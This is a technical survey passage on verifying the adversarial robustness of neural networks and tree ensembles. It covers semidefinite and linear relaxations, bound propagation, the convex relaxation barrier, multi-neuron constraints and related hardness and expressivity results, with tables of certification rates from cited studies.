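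Azuma, Kim and Yamashita (2025), in *Tight Semidefinite Relaxations for Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks*, prove that the SDP is exact for a single unit if the midpoint of its interval is not negative. Working out the maximum directly shows that the upper bound is also exact for a negative midpoint, as long as u is at least a third of |l|. Below that, the bound is

$$\frac{(u-l)^2}{8\,|l+u|},$$

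which is positive even for a unit that is always off. On the interval from −8 to −4 it is 1/6. Verifiers therefore usually run a cheaper method first and delete the units that it proves to be off.

### Units with positive output weights

In vector form, the 1 becomes a unit vector e, each input becomes a vector $x_j$, and the ordinary value of a quantity is its component along e. Let $p_i$ be the combination of input vectors that enters unit i. The constraint $\|z_i\|^2 = z_i \cdot p_i$ puts $z_i$ on the sphere that has the segment from 0 to $p_i$ as a diameter. The largest component along e on this sphere is

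$$\frac{e \cdot p_i + \|p_i\|}{2}.$$

An ordinary ReLU is (p + |p|)/2, so for a unit with a positive output weight, the SDP replaces the absolute value with the length of a vector. For a unit with a negative output weight, the optimum has the smallest permitted component, max(0, e · $p_i$), which is the ordinary ReLU.

The earlier network, max(0, x₁ + x₂) + max(0, x₁ − x₂), has a true maximum of 2ε on the box where both inputs lie between −ε and ε. The SDP bound is (1 + √2)ε, or about 2.41ε, reached when the vector for x₁ points along e and the vector for x₂ is at right angles to it. A linear relaxation that treats the two units separately gives 3ε.

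The SDP for the ℓ∞ Lipschitz constant overestimated this network's constant by the same factor of 1.21. The factors match because the two programs have the same value, apart from the factor ε, when the box is centred on the origin and the network has one hidden layer, no biases and no negative output weights. Eliminating the vectors for the hidden units from the Lipschitz program leaves the output program. For these networks, the output bound therefore has the same approximation factor as the Lipschitz bound, $K_G$, which is below 1.78.

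Linear relaxations have no such factor. Raghunathan and colleagues analyse networks with d inputs, each between −1 and 1, and m hidden units, with random input weights of 1 or −1 and output weights of 1. The linear relaxation always gives a bound of at least md/2. The SDP bound is at most the sum of the lengths of the $p_i$, which is at most √m · ‖W‖ · √d. For such a random matrix, the norm ‖W‖ is typically about √m + √d. With 10,000 inputs and 10,000 hidden units, the linear bound is at least 50 million and the SDP bound is about 2 million or less.

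They also tested the SDP on 1,000 handwritten digits with an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1. Two networks had one hidden layer of 500 units, and the third had hidden layers of 200, 100 and 50 units. The table gives the percentage of digits that each method failed to certify. The attack column gives the percentage with a known error, so the true percentage with an error lies between that figure and the lowest figure in the other columns.

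| Network | Attack | SDP for the output | Linear relaxation | Earlier SDP for the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer, trained for the gradient SDP | 15% | 20% | 97% | 35% |
| One hidden layer, trained for the linear relaxation | 18% | 20% | 22% | 93% |
| Three hidden layers, trained against attacks | 9% | 18% | 100% | not applicable |

The older methods work only on networks trained specifically for them, and the new SDP beats each of them even on those networks. The SDP took about 25 minutes per digit, compared with 5 minutes for the linear relaxation.

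### An infinite ratio on a triangle

Negative output weights destroy the approximation factor. The Positive Cut network for the triangle with weights 1, −2 and −2 is

$$\varphi(x) = |x_1 - x_2| - 2|x_1 - x_3| - 2|x_2 - x_3|,$$

and its largest output over any box around the origin is 0. In the SDP, the positive edge contributes the full length of the vector $x_1 - x_2$, while the negative edges subtract only components along e. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be opposite vectors of length ε at right angles to e, and let $x_3$ be 0. The negative edges then cost nothing, and the SDP's value is 2ε. The same rotation works for every graph, so on Positive Cut networks this SDP returns the value it would return if the negative edges were not there.

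Adding valid constraints can fix the bound for the triangle, but no polynomial-time SDP can fix it for every graph unless P = NP. By the Positive Cut theorem, solving an SDP with any finite approximation factor to within 1/4 would be enough to determine whether a graph has a positive cut. This limit applies to every polynomial-time relaxation in this section.

It also conflicts with a theorem by Azuma and colleagues, which states that the SDP is exact for every network with one hidden layer when the input set is a Euclidean ball. Verification is NP-hard on such sets too, so the theorem would imply P = NP. A single unit on the interval from −8 to 0, a ball in one dimension, is a counterexample, because the SDP returns 1 instead of 0. The error is in a step that projects the hidden vectors onto e but keeps fixed certain coefficients that depend on those vectors. Their result for boxes avoids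 this step. It covers networks in which each unit depends only on its own input, and it requires the condition on midpoints to hold for every unit.

### Conditions that guarantee a good bound

Zhang (2020), in *On the Tightness of Semidefinite Relaxations for Certifying Robustness to Adversarial Examples*, studies the exactness of the semidefinite relaxation for a related problem, which is to find the ℓ2 distance from a starting input $\hat x$ to the nearest input whose hidden values are within ρ of a target $\hat z$. The ordinary attack problem is the limit as ρ goes to infinity, where the ball of allowed hidden values becomes a half-space.

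For a single unit the geometry fits in a plane. Zhang uses the constraint $\|z\|^2 \le z \cdot x$, so for a given vector x the allowed vectors z lie in a ball with the segment from 0 to x as a diameter. When $\hat z$ is larger than ρ, the condition that this ball comes within ρ of the target is essentially

$$\|2\hat z e - x\| - \|x\| \le 2\rho.$$

The boundary of this region is one branch of a hyperbola with foci at 0 and $2\hat z e$. If the starting point is close enough below the tip of the branch, the tip is the nearest point of the region. In that case, the solution has rank one and the SDP is exact, because the tip is a multiple of e. If the starting point is farther away, the nearest point lies on the side of the branch.

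Suppose the target is 1, the starting input is −1 and ρ = 0.8. The unit has to reach 0.2, so the true distance is 1.2. The SDP finds a vector with a component of −0.28 along e and 0.75 across it, which is only 1.04 from the starting input. For this target and a start at or below zero, Zhang proves that the SDP is loose exactly when ρ is at least $1/(1 + |\hat x|)$, which is 0.5 here, and below 1.

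For a whole hidden layer, Zhang proves exactness in two cases. In the first, the starting input already meets the condition, so the distance is 0. The second requires ρ to be below a quarter of the smallest target value and the starting input to be not too far off. Every hidden unit is then on at every permitted input, so the network is linear there and the original problem was already convex. The theorem is therefore consistent with the hardness results, and it gives no exactness guarantee where units can switch.

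Smooth activation functions allow a different guarantee. Dvijotham, Stanforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Dual Approach to Scalable Verification of Deep Networks*, consider one hidden layer with an activation such as tanh, on an ℓ2 ball of radius ε. They replace the output with its quadratic Taylor approximation at the centre of the ball. An SDP maximises a quadratic function over a ball exactly, because there is only one quadratic constraint, whereas every ReLU adds another. The SDP's value therefore differs from the network's true maximum by at most the Taylor error:

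$$\kappa\varepsilon^3, \qquad \kappa = \frac16 \sum_i |c_i|\, \eta_i\, \|w_i\|^3.$$

Here $w_i$ and $c_i$ are the input and output weights of unit i, and $\eta_i$ is the largest absolute value of the activation's third derivative, which is 2 for tanh. For a tanh network where every $w_i$ has length 1 and the $|c_i|$ add up to 1, κ = 1/3. At ε = 0.1 the error is at most about 0.0003. At ε = 2 the bound on the error is about 2.7, which is larger than the width of the output's whole range, −1 to 1.

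The error is additive and known in advance, so adding it to the SDP's value gives a sound bound. Dvijotham and colleagues also prove that, for small enough balls, a simple iteration finds the exact maximum. Each step moves to the point on the sphere in the direction of the latest gradient. ReLU networks cannot have a guarantee like this, because the Positive Cut network has its kinks at the centre of the ball and is as hard on a tiny ball as on a large one.

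### More hidden layers

The SDP extends to deeper networks by repeating the ReLU constraints for every layer, but its errors can build up. Applying ReLU twice computes the same function as applying it once, but on the interval from −8 to 0 the SDP's bound rises from 1 for one layer to 2 for two. The bound of 2 is reached by an input vector with components −4 along e and 4 perpendicular to it, a first hidden vector with components 0 and 4, and a second with components 2 and 2, which together satisfy the ReLU constraints. Zhang explains the corresponding effect in the distance problem. With one layer, the first hidden vector must lie in a ball around the target, but with two it must lie in a region bounded by a hyperbola, where vectors with a component perpendicular to e are harder to exclude. In tests on a convolutional network for handwritten digits, Zhang reports that the relaxation was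 exact in 100 per cent of cases for the first layer alone and in none for two or more layers.

Raghunathan and colleagues reduce the build-up by first computing an interval for every hidden value and adding it as a quadratic constraint, as they do for the inputs. In the example, the interval for the first hidden value contains only 0, which makes the bound exact. On their test networks, leaving out these constraints for the hidden layers raised the uncertified share above 90 per cent.

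These constraints may cause trouble in very deep networks. Standard solvers rely on strict feasibility, meaning that some permitted matrix has only positive eigenvalues. Without it, a solver can become unstable and report a wrong optimum, so its bound may not be sound. Ueda, Kobayashi and colleagues (2025), in *Interior-Point Vanishing Problem in Semidefinite Relaxations for Neural Network Verification*, measured how strict feasibility depends on depth. They tested 50 problems at each depth, using networks with 20 units per layer and handwritten digits shrunk to 5 × 5 pixels. For each problem, they computed the largest value that the smallest eigenvalue of a permitted matrix can take.

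| Hidden layers | Problems the solver finished | Average smallest eigenvalue at best |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98% | 2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 8 | 98% | 4 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 10 | 18% | zero, up to rounding |
| 16 | 0% | zero, up to rounding |

Ueda and colleagues trace the loss mainly to the ReLU equations and the upper bounds on hidden values. Ordinary rounding was not the cause, because the solver worked with 512-bit numbers. They conclude that the interval constraints are harmful and bring no benefit, which is hard to reconcile with the large benefit that Raghunathan and colleagues measured on shallower networks. With their own modifications, Ueda and colleagues solved 88 per cent of the problems on which existing methods had failed.

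### SDP-CROWN

The full SDP has a variable for every pair of units, and its solution time grows roughly with the cube of the number of units. Bound propagation takes far less computation. It works backwards through the layers to construct a linear function that stays below the output on the whole input set. For an ℓ2 ball of radius ρ in n dimensions, the usual methods construct this function for the surrounding box, whose corners are √n·ρ from the centre. *SDP-CROWN* (Chiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses an SDP to construct it for the ball itself.

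For one layer, the task is to find an offset h such that c · max(0, x) ≥ g · x + h for every x in the ball around $\hat x$, where bound propagation supplies the slopes g. The dual of the SDP gives a formula:

$$h = -\frac12\Big(\lambda\,(\rho^2 - \|\hat x\|_2^2) + \frac1\lambda \|\phi\|_2^2\Big), \qquad \phi_i = \min(0,\; s_i,\; c_i - s_i),$$

where $s_i$ is short for $g_i + \lambda \hat x_i$. Every λ > 0 gives a valid offset, so the method adds only one parameter per layer and stays sound if the search for the best λ stops early.

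When the ball is centred on the origin, the best λ gives the exact offset for these slopes, $-\rho\|\min(g, 0)\|_2$. Ordinary bound propagation gives the same expression with the ℓ1 norm in place of the ℓ2 norm. The ℓ1 norm of a vector with n entries is at most √n times its ℓ2 norm, so the best λ shrinks the offset by a factor of at most √n.

For −max(0, x₁) − max(0, x₂) on the unit disc, with slopes of −1/2, the offset of the linear lower bound improves from −1 to −0.71. Minimising the linear function over the disc subtracts another 0.71, so the lower bound on the output improves from −1.71 to −1.41, which is the true minimum. With 100 such units, it improves from −55 to −10, which is also the true minimum. The evidence for other centres and for deeper networks is experimental.

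Chiu and colleagues trained networks to have small Lipschitz bounds and tested each on 200 images. The table shows the percentage of images that each method verified in ℓ2 and the average time per image. For the product of layer norms, the time is instead the total for computing the Lipschitz constant. The attack column gives an upper limit on the percentage that any sound verifier could verify.

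| Network and radius | Limit from attacks | SDP-CROWN | α-CROWN (bound propagation) | Product of layer norms | Full SDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, digits, 1.0 | 54% | 32.5%, 2.5 s | 1.5%, 1.2 s | 29%, 0.02 s | 53%, 0.3 h |
| Small convolutional, digits, 0.3 | 84.5% | 81.5%, 12 s | 0%, 17 s | 77.5%, 0.1 s | too slow |
| Large convolutional, colour photos, 8/255 | 72.5% | 63.5%, 73 s | 2.5%, 47 s | 47.5%, 1.2 s | too slow |

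The largest network has about 65,000 units. On the smallest network, the full SDP verified nearly all the inputs for which the attack found no adversarial example, while SDP-CROWN failed to verify about two fifths of them. The factor of √n therefore describes SDP-CROWN's gain over bound propagation and doesn't limit how far its bounds can be from the true values.

### Completely positive programs

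A convex program can be exact for every ReLU network if it doesn't have to be easy to solve. We can write the input p to each ReLU as p = a − b, where a = max(0, p) is its positive part and b = max(0, −p) is its negative part. Both parts are nonnegative, and the ReLU constraint becomes ab = 0. The input constraints are expressed with slack variables, which measure the distance from a bound and are also nonnegative.

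A matrix is completely positive if it is a sum of matrices $ww^{\top}$ where each w has no negative entries. *(DNN)²* (Zhang, Papalia and colleagues, 2026) reports that Brown and colleagues proved in 2022 that the relaxation is exact if P has to be completely positive. The entry for ab is then a sum of nonnegative terms, so if it is 0, every term is 0. Each w therefore satisfies the ReLU constraints by itself, whereas the ordinary SDP requires this only on average. If the program also includes the squares of its linear equations, each w satisfies those too. P is then an average of actual computations of the network, and the average output cannot exceed the largest. In the example on the interval from −8 to 0, the input 4 is excluded because its slack, 0 − 4, would be negative.

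This does not contradict the hardness theorem, because a convex program can still be hard to solve. Even testing whether a given matrix is completely positive is NP-hard.

The doubly non-negative relaxation keeps two easily tested consequences of complete positivity, that P has no negative eigenvalues and no negative entries. It is also an SDP, and is stronger than that of Raghunathan and colleagues. On the interval from −8 to 0, the product of z and the slack −x can't be negative, so P[xz] is at most 0. Since P[z²] equals P[xz], z must be 0, and the bound is exact. The new constraints also exclude the vectors that gave the triangle its false value of 2ε. If P ≠ NP, the relaxation must still have an infinite ratio on some other graph.

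Zhang and colleagues compared it with an exact mixed-integer solver on 100 small, ordinary ReLU networks. It matched the exact value in 95 per cent of the verification instances, while the ordinary SDP left significant gaps on the same networks.

To save time, they write P as $YY^{\top}$, where Y has only two columns. In their tests, the solution time then grew linearly with the size of the network, while that of a standard interior-point solver grew with its cube. But the factored problem is no longer convex, and a solver may stop at a local optimum. When minimizing the output, the value at such a point can be above the true minimum, so it may not be a valid lower bound. Proving that the point is globally optimal requires constraint multipliers for which a certain matrix has no negative eigenvalues. The extra constraints allow many different multipliers, and those that the solver returns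 may fail this test even at the global optimum. Zhang and colleagues therefore search among the valid multipliers for those that maximize the matrix's smallest eigenvalue. In their experiments, they could reliably distinguish global optima from local ones this way.

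## Fast linear bounds and their measured looseness

Linear bounds take far less computation than the full SDP, and verifiers for larger networks mostly use them. On some simple networks, the error of these bounds grows by 50% with each hidden layer. On the smallest trained networks, where the exact radius is known, an early linear-bound method certified a radius between a third and two fifths of the exact value.

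### Three ways to enclose a ReLU

Every method here starts with lower and upper bounds, l and u, on the input p to a unit whose output is z = max(0, p). If l ≥ 0, the unit is always on and z = p. If u ≤ 0, the unit is always off and z = 0. Otherwise the unit is unstable, and the methods differ in what information they keep about the relation between z and p.

Interval arithmetic, the fast method from the first example network, takes the worst case for each unit separately. It keeps only the range, 0 ≤ z ≤ u. Even for a unit that is always on, it keeps the range of z and drops the equality z = p.

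Fast-Lin, the method of Weng and colleagues, puts an unstable unit between two parallel lines:

$$\frac{u}{u-l}\,p \;\le\; z \;\le\; \frac{u}{u-l}\,(p - l).$$

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph, and the lower line is parallel to it and passes through the origin.

The triangle relaxation keeps the upper line and replaces the lower one with two constraints, z ≥ 0 and z ≥ p. The three lines enclose the smallest convex region that contains the graph. But with two lower constraints per unit, finding the best bound requires solving a linear program.

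The earlier network max(0, x₁ + x₂) + max(0, x₁ − x₂) is small enough to work through all three methods by hand. If both inputs lie between −1 and 1, the number p entering each unit lies between −2 and 2. Interval arithmetic gives each unit a range from 0 to 2 and the output a range from 0 to 4. Fast-Lin bounds each unit between the lines p/2 and p/2 + 1. The two values of p add up to 2x₁, so the output lies between x₁ and x₁ + 2, and therefore between −1 and 3. The triangle relaxation uses the same upper lines, so its upper bound is also 3, but its lower bound is 0.

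The last column of the table supposes, as before, that the decision at the origin flips when the output reaches 4.

| Method | Lower bound | Upper bound | Certified ℓ∞ radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Fast-Lin | −1 | 3 | 1.33 |
| Triangle relaxation | 0 | 3 | 1.33 |
| SDP | 0 | 2.41 | 1.66 |
| Exact | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Fast-Lin's lower bound is worse than interval arithmetic's because its lower line drops below zero. Two later methods, DeepPoly and CROWN, choose either z ≥ 0 or z ≥ p for each unit, whichever leaves the smaller area. Baader, Müller and colleagues point out in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (2023) that the two methods are mathematically the same.

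Fast-Lin is a form of bound propagation that produces one linear function above the output and one below it. It needs no solver, because the largest value of a linear function a · x over the ℓp ball of radius ε around $x_0$ is $a \cdot x_0 + \varepsilon\|a\|_q$, where $\|\cdot\|_q$ is the dual norm. In a deep network, Fast-Lin must first compute intervals for the hidden units, so it bounds each unit of the second layer as if it were an output, then each unit of the third layer, and so on.

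### How the error grows from layer to layer

A loose interval in one layer moves the lines in the next layer further apart. The maximum of several numbers shows how fast this can go. The larger of two numbers is

$$\max(x_1, x_2) = x_2 + \max(0,\, x_1 - x_2),$$

and a knockout tournament like the one in the set cover network finds the largest of 2ᵏ numbers with k hidden layers.

If all the inputs lie between 0 and 1, then x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1 in the first round, so the upper line for the unstable unit is (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2. The winner is then at most (x₁ + x₂ + 1)/2, which can be as large as 1.5. In the second round, the difference between two winners could lie between −1.5 and 1.5, and the same calculation gives an upper bound of 2.25. Each further round multiplies the bound by 1.5, although the true maximum is always 1.

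| Numbers compared | Hidden layers | Interval arithmetic | Fast-Lin and triangle | True maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 4 | 2.25 | 1 |
| 8 | 3 | 8 | 3.4 | 1 |
| 1,024 | 10 | 1,024 | 57.7 | 1 |

Fast-Lin doesn't always beat interval arithmetic, even on upper bounds. The function max(0, x) − max(0, −x) equals x. For a stack of k copies with an input between −1 and 1, interval arithmetic and the triangle relaxation both return the exact range, but Fast-Lin's bounds grow to ±1.5ᵏ. Interval arithmetic takes very little computation, so a sensible implementation computes both and keeps the better bound at every unit.

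### The measurements of 2018

Weng and colleagues compared Fast-Lin's certified radius with the exact radius from Reluplex, where Reluplex could finish, and with the smallest adversarial change that an attack found. The table shows some of their ℓ∞ results, each an average over 100 images. They call the network with six hidden layers a seven-layer network.

| Network | Certified radius | Exact radius | Attack | Attack divided by certified |
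|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 1 hidden layer of 20 | 0.0309 | 0.0777 | 0.0806 | 2.6 |
| Digits, 2 hidden layers of 20 | 0.0229 | 0.0682 | 0.0811 | 3.5 |
| Digits, 1 hidden layer of 1,024 | 0.0308 | unknown | 0.129 | 4.2 |
| Digits, 2 hidden layers of 1,024 | 0.0222 | unknown | 0.148 | 6.7 |
| Digits, 3 hidden layers of 1,024 | 0.0082 | unknown | 0.130 | 15.8 |
| Colour photos, 6 hidden layers of 1,024 | 0.00134 | unknown | 0.0218 | 16.3 |

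Only the first two rows measure an approximation ratio. Dividing the exact radius by the certified one gives 2.5 for the first network and 3.0 for the second. (These are ratios of averages, so the ratio for a single image may be better or worse.)

For the photo network, the certificate and the attack only place the true average radius between 0.00134 and 0.0218, so it is between 1 and 16.3 times the certified average. A ratio of 1 would mean that Fast-Lin's bound was exact and that the attack missed adversarial examples 16 times closer than those it found. That is hard to believe, since the attack came within 4 and 19 per cent of the exact radius on the toy networks, but the table doesn't rule it out. CLEVER, which estimates the radius from sampled gradients, gave 0.0112 for the photo network. Its estimate for the first toy network was 45 per cent below the exact value, so it isn't accurate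 enough to determine the ratio.

The same caution applies to the way the gap grows with depth in the three large digit networks. From one hidden layer to three, the certified radius falls to about a quarter of its value, while the attack's result hardly changes. We would expect this if the error compounds from layer to layer, but the networks also differ in their weights.

Fast-Lin took about 11 seconds per image on the photo network. On the network with one hidden layer of 1,024 units, it took 0.16 seconds, while a verifier based on linear programming took 21 seconds and certified a radius only 10 per cent larger. This small gain raised the question of whether any method of this type could do much better.

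### The convex relaxation barrier

*A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) identifies the tightest bound possible for any method that replaces each activation function separately with a convex region, using only an interval for the function's input. These methods include interval arithmetic, Fast-Lin, DeepPoly and CROWN. For ReLU networks, the tightest bound comes from the triangle relaxation with the best intervals that the relaxation itself can supply. This bound is the barrier in the paper's title, and in the tournament network it is 1.5ᵏ.

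Salman and colleagues prove that the dual problem used by Dvijotham and colleagues cannot get past the barrier. Although the dual is derived from the original network without an explicit relaxation, its best value is exactly the same as that of the convex relaxation.

Computing the barrier on a real network requires solving many linear programs. Each hidden unit needs one for its lower limit and one for its upper limit, and these must be solved layer by layer before the linear programs for the output. A network with 10,000 units needs on the order of 100,000 linear programs for ten images. Salman and colleagues ran theirs on a cluster of 1,000 machines and used more than 22 years of processor time.

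They then searched for the largest ℓ∞ radius that each method could certify on ten images per dataset. For digit networks with ordinary or adversarial training, the radius found by the attack was 1.5 to 5 times the certified radius. On colour photos it was about 1.5 to 2 times. For a small convolutional digit network with ordinary training, the average radius was 0.0150 with a fast method that takes as much computation as Fast-Lin, 0.0189 with the best relaxation and 0.0527 with the attack. The 22 years of computation therefore increased the certified radius by about a quarter, while the attack's upper bound allowed a radius up to 3.5 times as large as the fast method's.

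These factors also compare a certificate with an attack, but a second experiment shows that the relaxation causes much of the gap. It used an adversarially trained digit network with two hidden layers of 100 units, at radius 0.1. An exact solver, limited to one hour per image, proved that between 16.3 and 34.4 per cent of images have an error within that radius. The best relaxation could only prove that at most 61.6 per cent do. So for at least 27 per cent of the images, the network is robust but no method in the class can prove it.

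The gap depends heavily on how the network is trained. When Salman and colleagues trained the same architecture to do well under a linear relaxation, the exact share at radius 0.1 was 14.5 per cent and the relaxation's upper bound was 17.2 per cent.

### Joint constraints on the inputs of a unit

The class excludes SDPs, which relate units to each other, and relaxations that constrain a unit's output using more than the single number entering its activation function. Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues (2020), in *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited*, use a relaxation of the second kind, which treats one unit at a time but relates its output to all of its inputs.

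In the small network with inputs between −1 and 1, the unit $z_1 = \max(0, x_1 + x_2)$ satisfies $z_1 \le 1 + x_2$, because $x_1$ is at most 1 and $1 + x_2$ is never negative. Similarly, $z_2 = \max(0, x_1 - x_2)$ satisfies $z_2 \le 1 - x_2$. Adding the two constraints gives an upper bound of 2 on $z_1 + z_2$, which is the true maximum. The triangle relaxation doesn't include these constraints because it bounds each unit using only that unit's total input, which is $x_1 + x_2$ for $z_1$. At the input (1, 0), the relaxation allows $z_1$ to be 1.5, whereas the constraint $z_1 \le 1 + x_2$ limits $z_1$ to 1.

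For a unit whose inputs range over a box, Tjandraatmadja and colleagues give the complete list of constraints that describe the smallest convex region. The triangle relaxation's upper limit can exceed the one these constraints give by an amount proportional to the number of inputs. A unit with 20 inputs can have up to 1.8 million constraints, but given a candidate solution, an algorithm can find the one it violates most in time proportional to the number of inputs. A verifier can therefore solve the triangle relaxation, add the violated constraints and solve again. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues built one verifier of this kind, OptC2V, and a faster one, FastC2V. FastC2V substitutes lines backwards as DeepPoly does, but may replace a unit's upper line with one of the new constraints.

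The table shows how many of the first 1,000 test images each method verified on three networks that classify digits, and the average time per image. The 6x100 and 9x200 networks are fully connected, with 100 and 200 units per layer respectively. ConvBig is a convolutional network trained to be easy to verify.

| Method | 6x100 | 9x200 | ConvBig |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepPoly | 160, 0.7 s | 259, 5.6 s | 652, 7.4 s |
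| Triangle relaxation | 201, 51 s | 307, 2,825 s | 743, 25 s |
| FastC2V | 279, 8.7 s | 392, 57 s | 691, 16 s |
| OptC2V | 429, 137 s | 528, 3,451 s | 771, 102 s |
| kPoly | 441 | 506 | 736 |
| Limit from attacks | 842 | 911 | 831 |

FastC2V verified more images than the triangle relaxation on six of the seven networks in the full comparison, usually in a fraction of the time. It is just outside the class of methods limited by the 2019 barrier, and it passed that barrier within a year.

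### Joint constraints on several units

The remaining method in the table, kPoly, comes from Singh and colleagues and constrains small groups of unstable units in the same layer together. A network with a single input shows what this adds, because a joint constraint on one input is the same as the triangle. Take

$$f(x) = \max(0,\, x) - 2\max(0,\, x - 1)$$

for x between −2 and 2. The function is 0 up to x = 0, rises to 1 at x = 1 and falls back to 0 at x = 2. At x = 1 the triangle relaxation lets the first unit be 1.5 while the second is 0, so its upper bound is 1.5. The outputs of the two units always satisfy $z_1 \le 1 + 2z_2$, and this one constraint brings the bound down to 1.

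Treating units in groups tightens the bound less if the region assumed for their inputs is already too large. In the tournament, joint constraints on the inputs give the exact maximum for two numbers. For four numbers they only lower the bound from 2.25 to 1.5, because the second-round unit receives the outputs of four first-round units and the constraints let each output vary freely within its own interval. *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024) shows that a stronger relaxation avoids this by taking the convex hull over all the values that can enter the layer together instead of over a box. If the network compares the numbers one after another, this relaxation gives a bound of exactly 1, however many numbers there are.

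### Which functions a relaxation can bound exactly

All the networks so far may be hard to bound only because of how they represent their functions. A different network for the same function might be easy to bound, and training could in principle produce it. Several theorems establish when such a network exists.

Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, consider three points on a line, −2, 0 and 2, where the decision should be "no", "yes" and "no". The best possible classifier is robust at each point for every radius below 1, so its output must be 0 at −1 and at 1. They prove that whenever a ReLU network of any depth has the same output at two inputs, interval arithmetic on some interval strictly between them returns a range that contains this output. Interval arithmetic therefore can't exclude 0 on some interval inside (−1,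 1), and it fails to certify robustness for some radius below 1.

The theorem rules out little beyond perfect certification. According to Baader and colleagues, earlier work had shown that for any continuous function on a bounded region and any chosen error, some ReLU network approximates the function and has interval bounds accurate to within that error on every box. Interval arithmetic can therefore certify a radius of 0.99 at all three points for some network.

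The limit is more serious for networks with one hidden layer. Mirman and colleagues consider points spaced 2 apart on a line, with outputs alternating between 1 and −1. They prove that once there are 2/α + 5 points (rounded up), no network with one hidden layer lets interval arithmetic certify a radius α at all of them. For α = 0.1 that is 25 points. Such a network can easily be robust at any number of these points, but its output has to zigzag. The slopes of its units cancel in the output, whereas interval arithmetic adds their absolute values, and the sum becomes too large towards one end of the line or the other.

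For the other relaxations, Baader and colleagues ask which continuous piecewise linear functions have a network with exact bounds on every box of inputs. With a single input, the answer depends on the method:

| Relaxation | Monotone functions | Convex functions | All functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | yes | no | no |
| DeepPoly, triangle | yes | yes | left open |
| Joint constraints on all units of a layer | yes | yes | yes |

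No ReLU network that computes the two-input function max(x₁, x₂) has exact triangle-relaxation bounds on every box, even though the function is convex and monotone. Joint constraints on the inputs of one unit give exact bounds on every box for the network x₂ + max(0, x₁ − x₂), which computes the same function.

Mao and colleagues carry the negative results to much stronger relaxations. Their layerwise relaxation takes the exact convex hull of an entire layer, however many units it has. To see it fail, let x₁ and x₂ lie between −1 and 1, and let the first hidden layer compute

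$$u_1 = \max(0,\, -x_1 - 1.5x_2 - 0.5), \qquad u_2 = \max(0,\, -x_1 + 1.5x_2 - 0.5).$$

If both units are on, their sum is −2x₁ − 1, which is at most 1. If only one is on, the sum can reach 2. The second hidden layer has four units and computes |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|, which is never below 1. However, the first layer can produce (2, 0) and (0, 2), so the convex hull of its outputs contains their midpoint (1, 1), where the second layer would compute 0. Later layers cannot remove that point. The relaxation's lower bound is therefore 0, and multiplying the output by a large enough number makes the error arbitrarily large.

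A relaxation that treats several layers jointly would succeed on this example, so Mao and colleagues insert layers between its two halves that only copy their input. A relaxation that jointly covers any fixed fraction of the layers, even 99 per cent, then fails if the network is deep enough. A relaxation that covers all the layers jointly is exact by definition.

They also prove a positive result. For every continuous piecewise linear function and any one convex region of inputs, some network computes the function there and has exact bounds under the layerwise relaxation. The proof adds layers that clip the output to its true range, so whoever builds the network has to know the answer already. Mao and colleagues contrast this with the failure of the triangle relaxation on max(x₁, x₂), but the two theorems set different tasks, since Baader and colleagues demand exact bounds on every box at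 once. For a single region, clipping works even with interval arithmetic. On the unit square,

$$1 - \max\big(0,\; 1 - \max(0,\; x_2 + \max(0,\, x_1 - x_2))\big)$$

equals the larger of x₁ and x₂, and interval arithmetic returns its exact range, 0 to 1.

### Limits of a method and limits of all fast algorithms

None of these impossibility theorems assumes P ≠ NP, and they hold no matter how long the relaxation takes to compute, but each applies to only one way of calculating bounds. The triangle relaxation can't bound max(x₁, x₂) exactly on every box, but this function never decreases when an input grows, so evaluating it at two corners of the box gives the exact range. Similarly, a relaxation fails if it processes the copying layers of Mao and colleagues unchanged, but a program can avoid this problem by deleting those layers first.

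The Positive Cut theorem, by contrast, covers every polynomial-time algorithm but depends on P ≠ NP. It also does not identify which networks a particular verifier will handle poorly, whereas the tournament network shows exactly where the triangle relaxation loses its factor of 1.5.

The layerwise relaxation of Mao and colleagues is subject to both kinds of limit. With one hidden layer it is exact, because the output is a linear function of the hidden values and so its maximum over their convex hull equals its maximum over the values themselves. Computing it is therefore NP-hard by the Positive Cut theorem, and no fast verifier can do so if P ≠ NP. With two hidden layers the relaxation is no longer exact.

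## The radius of decision trees and tree ensembles

Decision trees are simpler than ReLU networks, and the exact radius of a single tree takes only linear time to compute. But in practice, people usually add up the outputs of many trees. The radius of such a sum can be easy to compute, easy to approximate but hard to compute exactly, or hard to approximate within any useful factor. The difficulty depends on the norm, on how many splits each tree has, and on how close together the thresholds of different trees lie. Trees are step functions, so they have no Lipschitz constant, and the bounds for ReLU networks don't apply to them.

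### One tree

A decision tree applies a series of tests to an input, such as x₁ ≤ 4. Each test compares one coordinate of the input, called a feature, with a threshold. The result leads to another test or to a leaf, which holds the decision. The inputs that reach a given leaf form a box, because each test on the way bounds one coordinate from above or below.

Suppose a tree first tests x₁ ≤ 4, then tests x₂ ≤ 3 if that is true and x₂ ≤ 2 if it is false. The decision is "yes" if the second test is true and "no" if it is false. The starting input is (2, 0), where the decision is "yes".

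| Box of the leaf | Decision | Smallest change from (2, 0) | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ ≤ 4, x₂ ≤ 3 | yes | none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ ≤ 4, x₂ > 3 | no | (0, 3) | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| x₁ > 4, x₂ ≤ 2 | yes | (2, 0) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| x₁ > 4, x₂ > 2 | no | (2, 2) | 2 | 2.83 | 4 |

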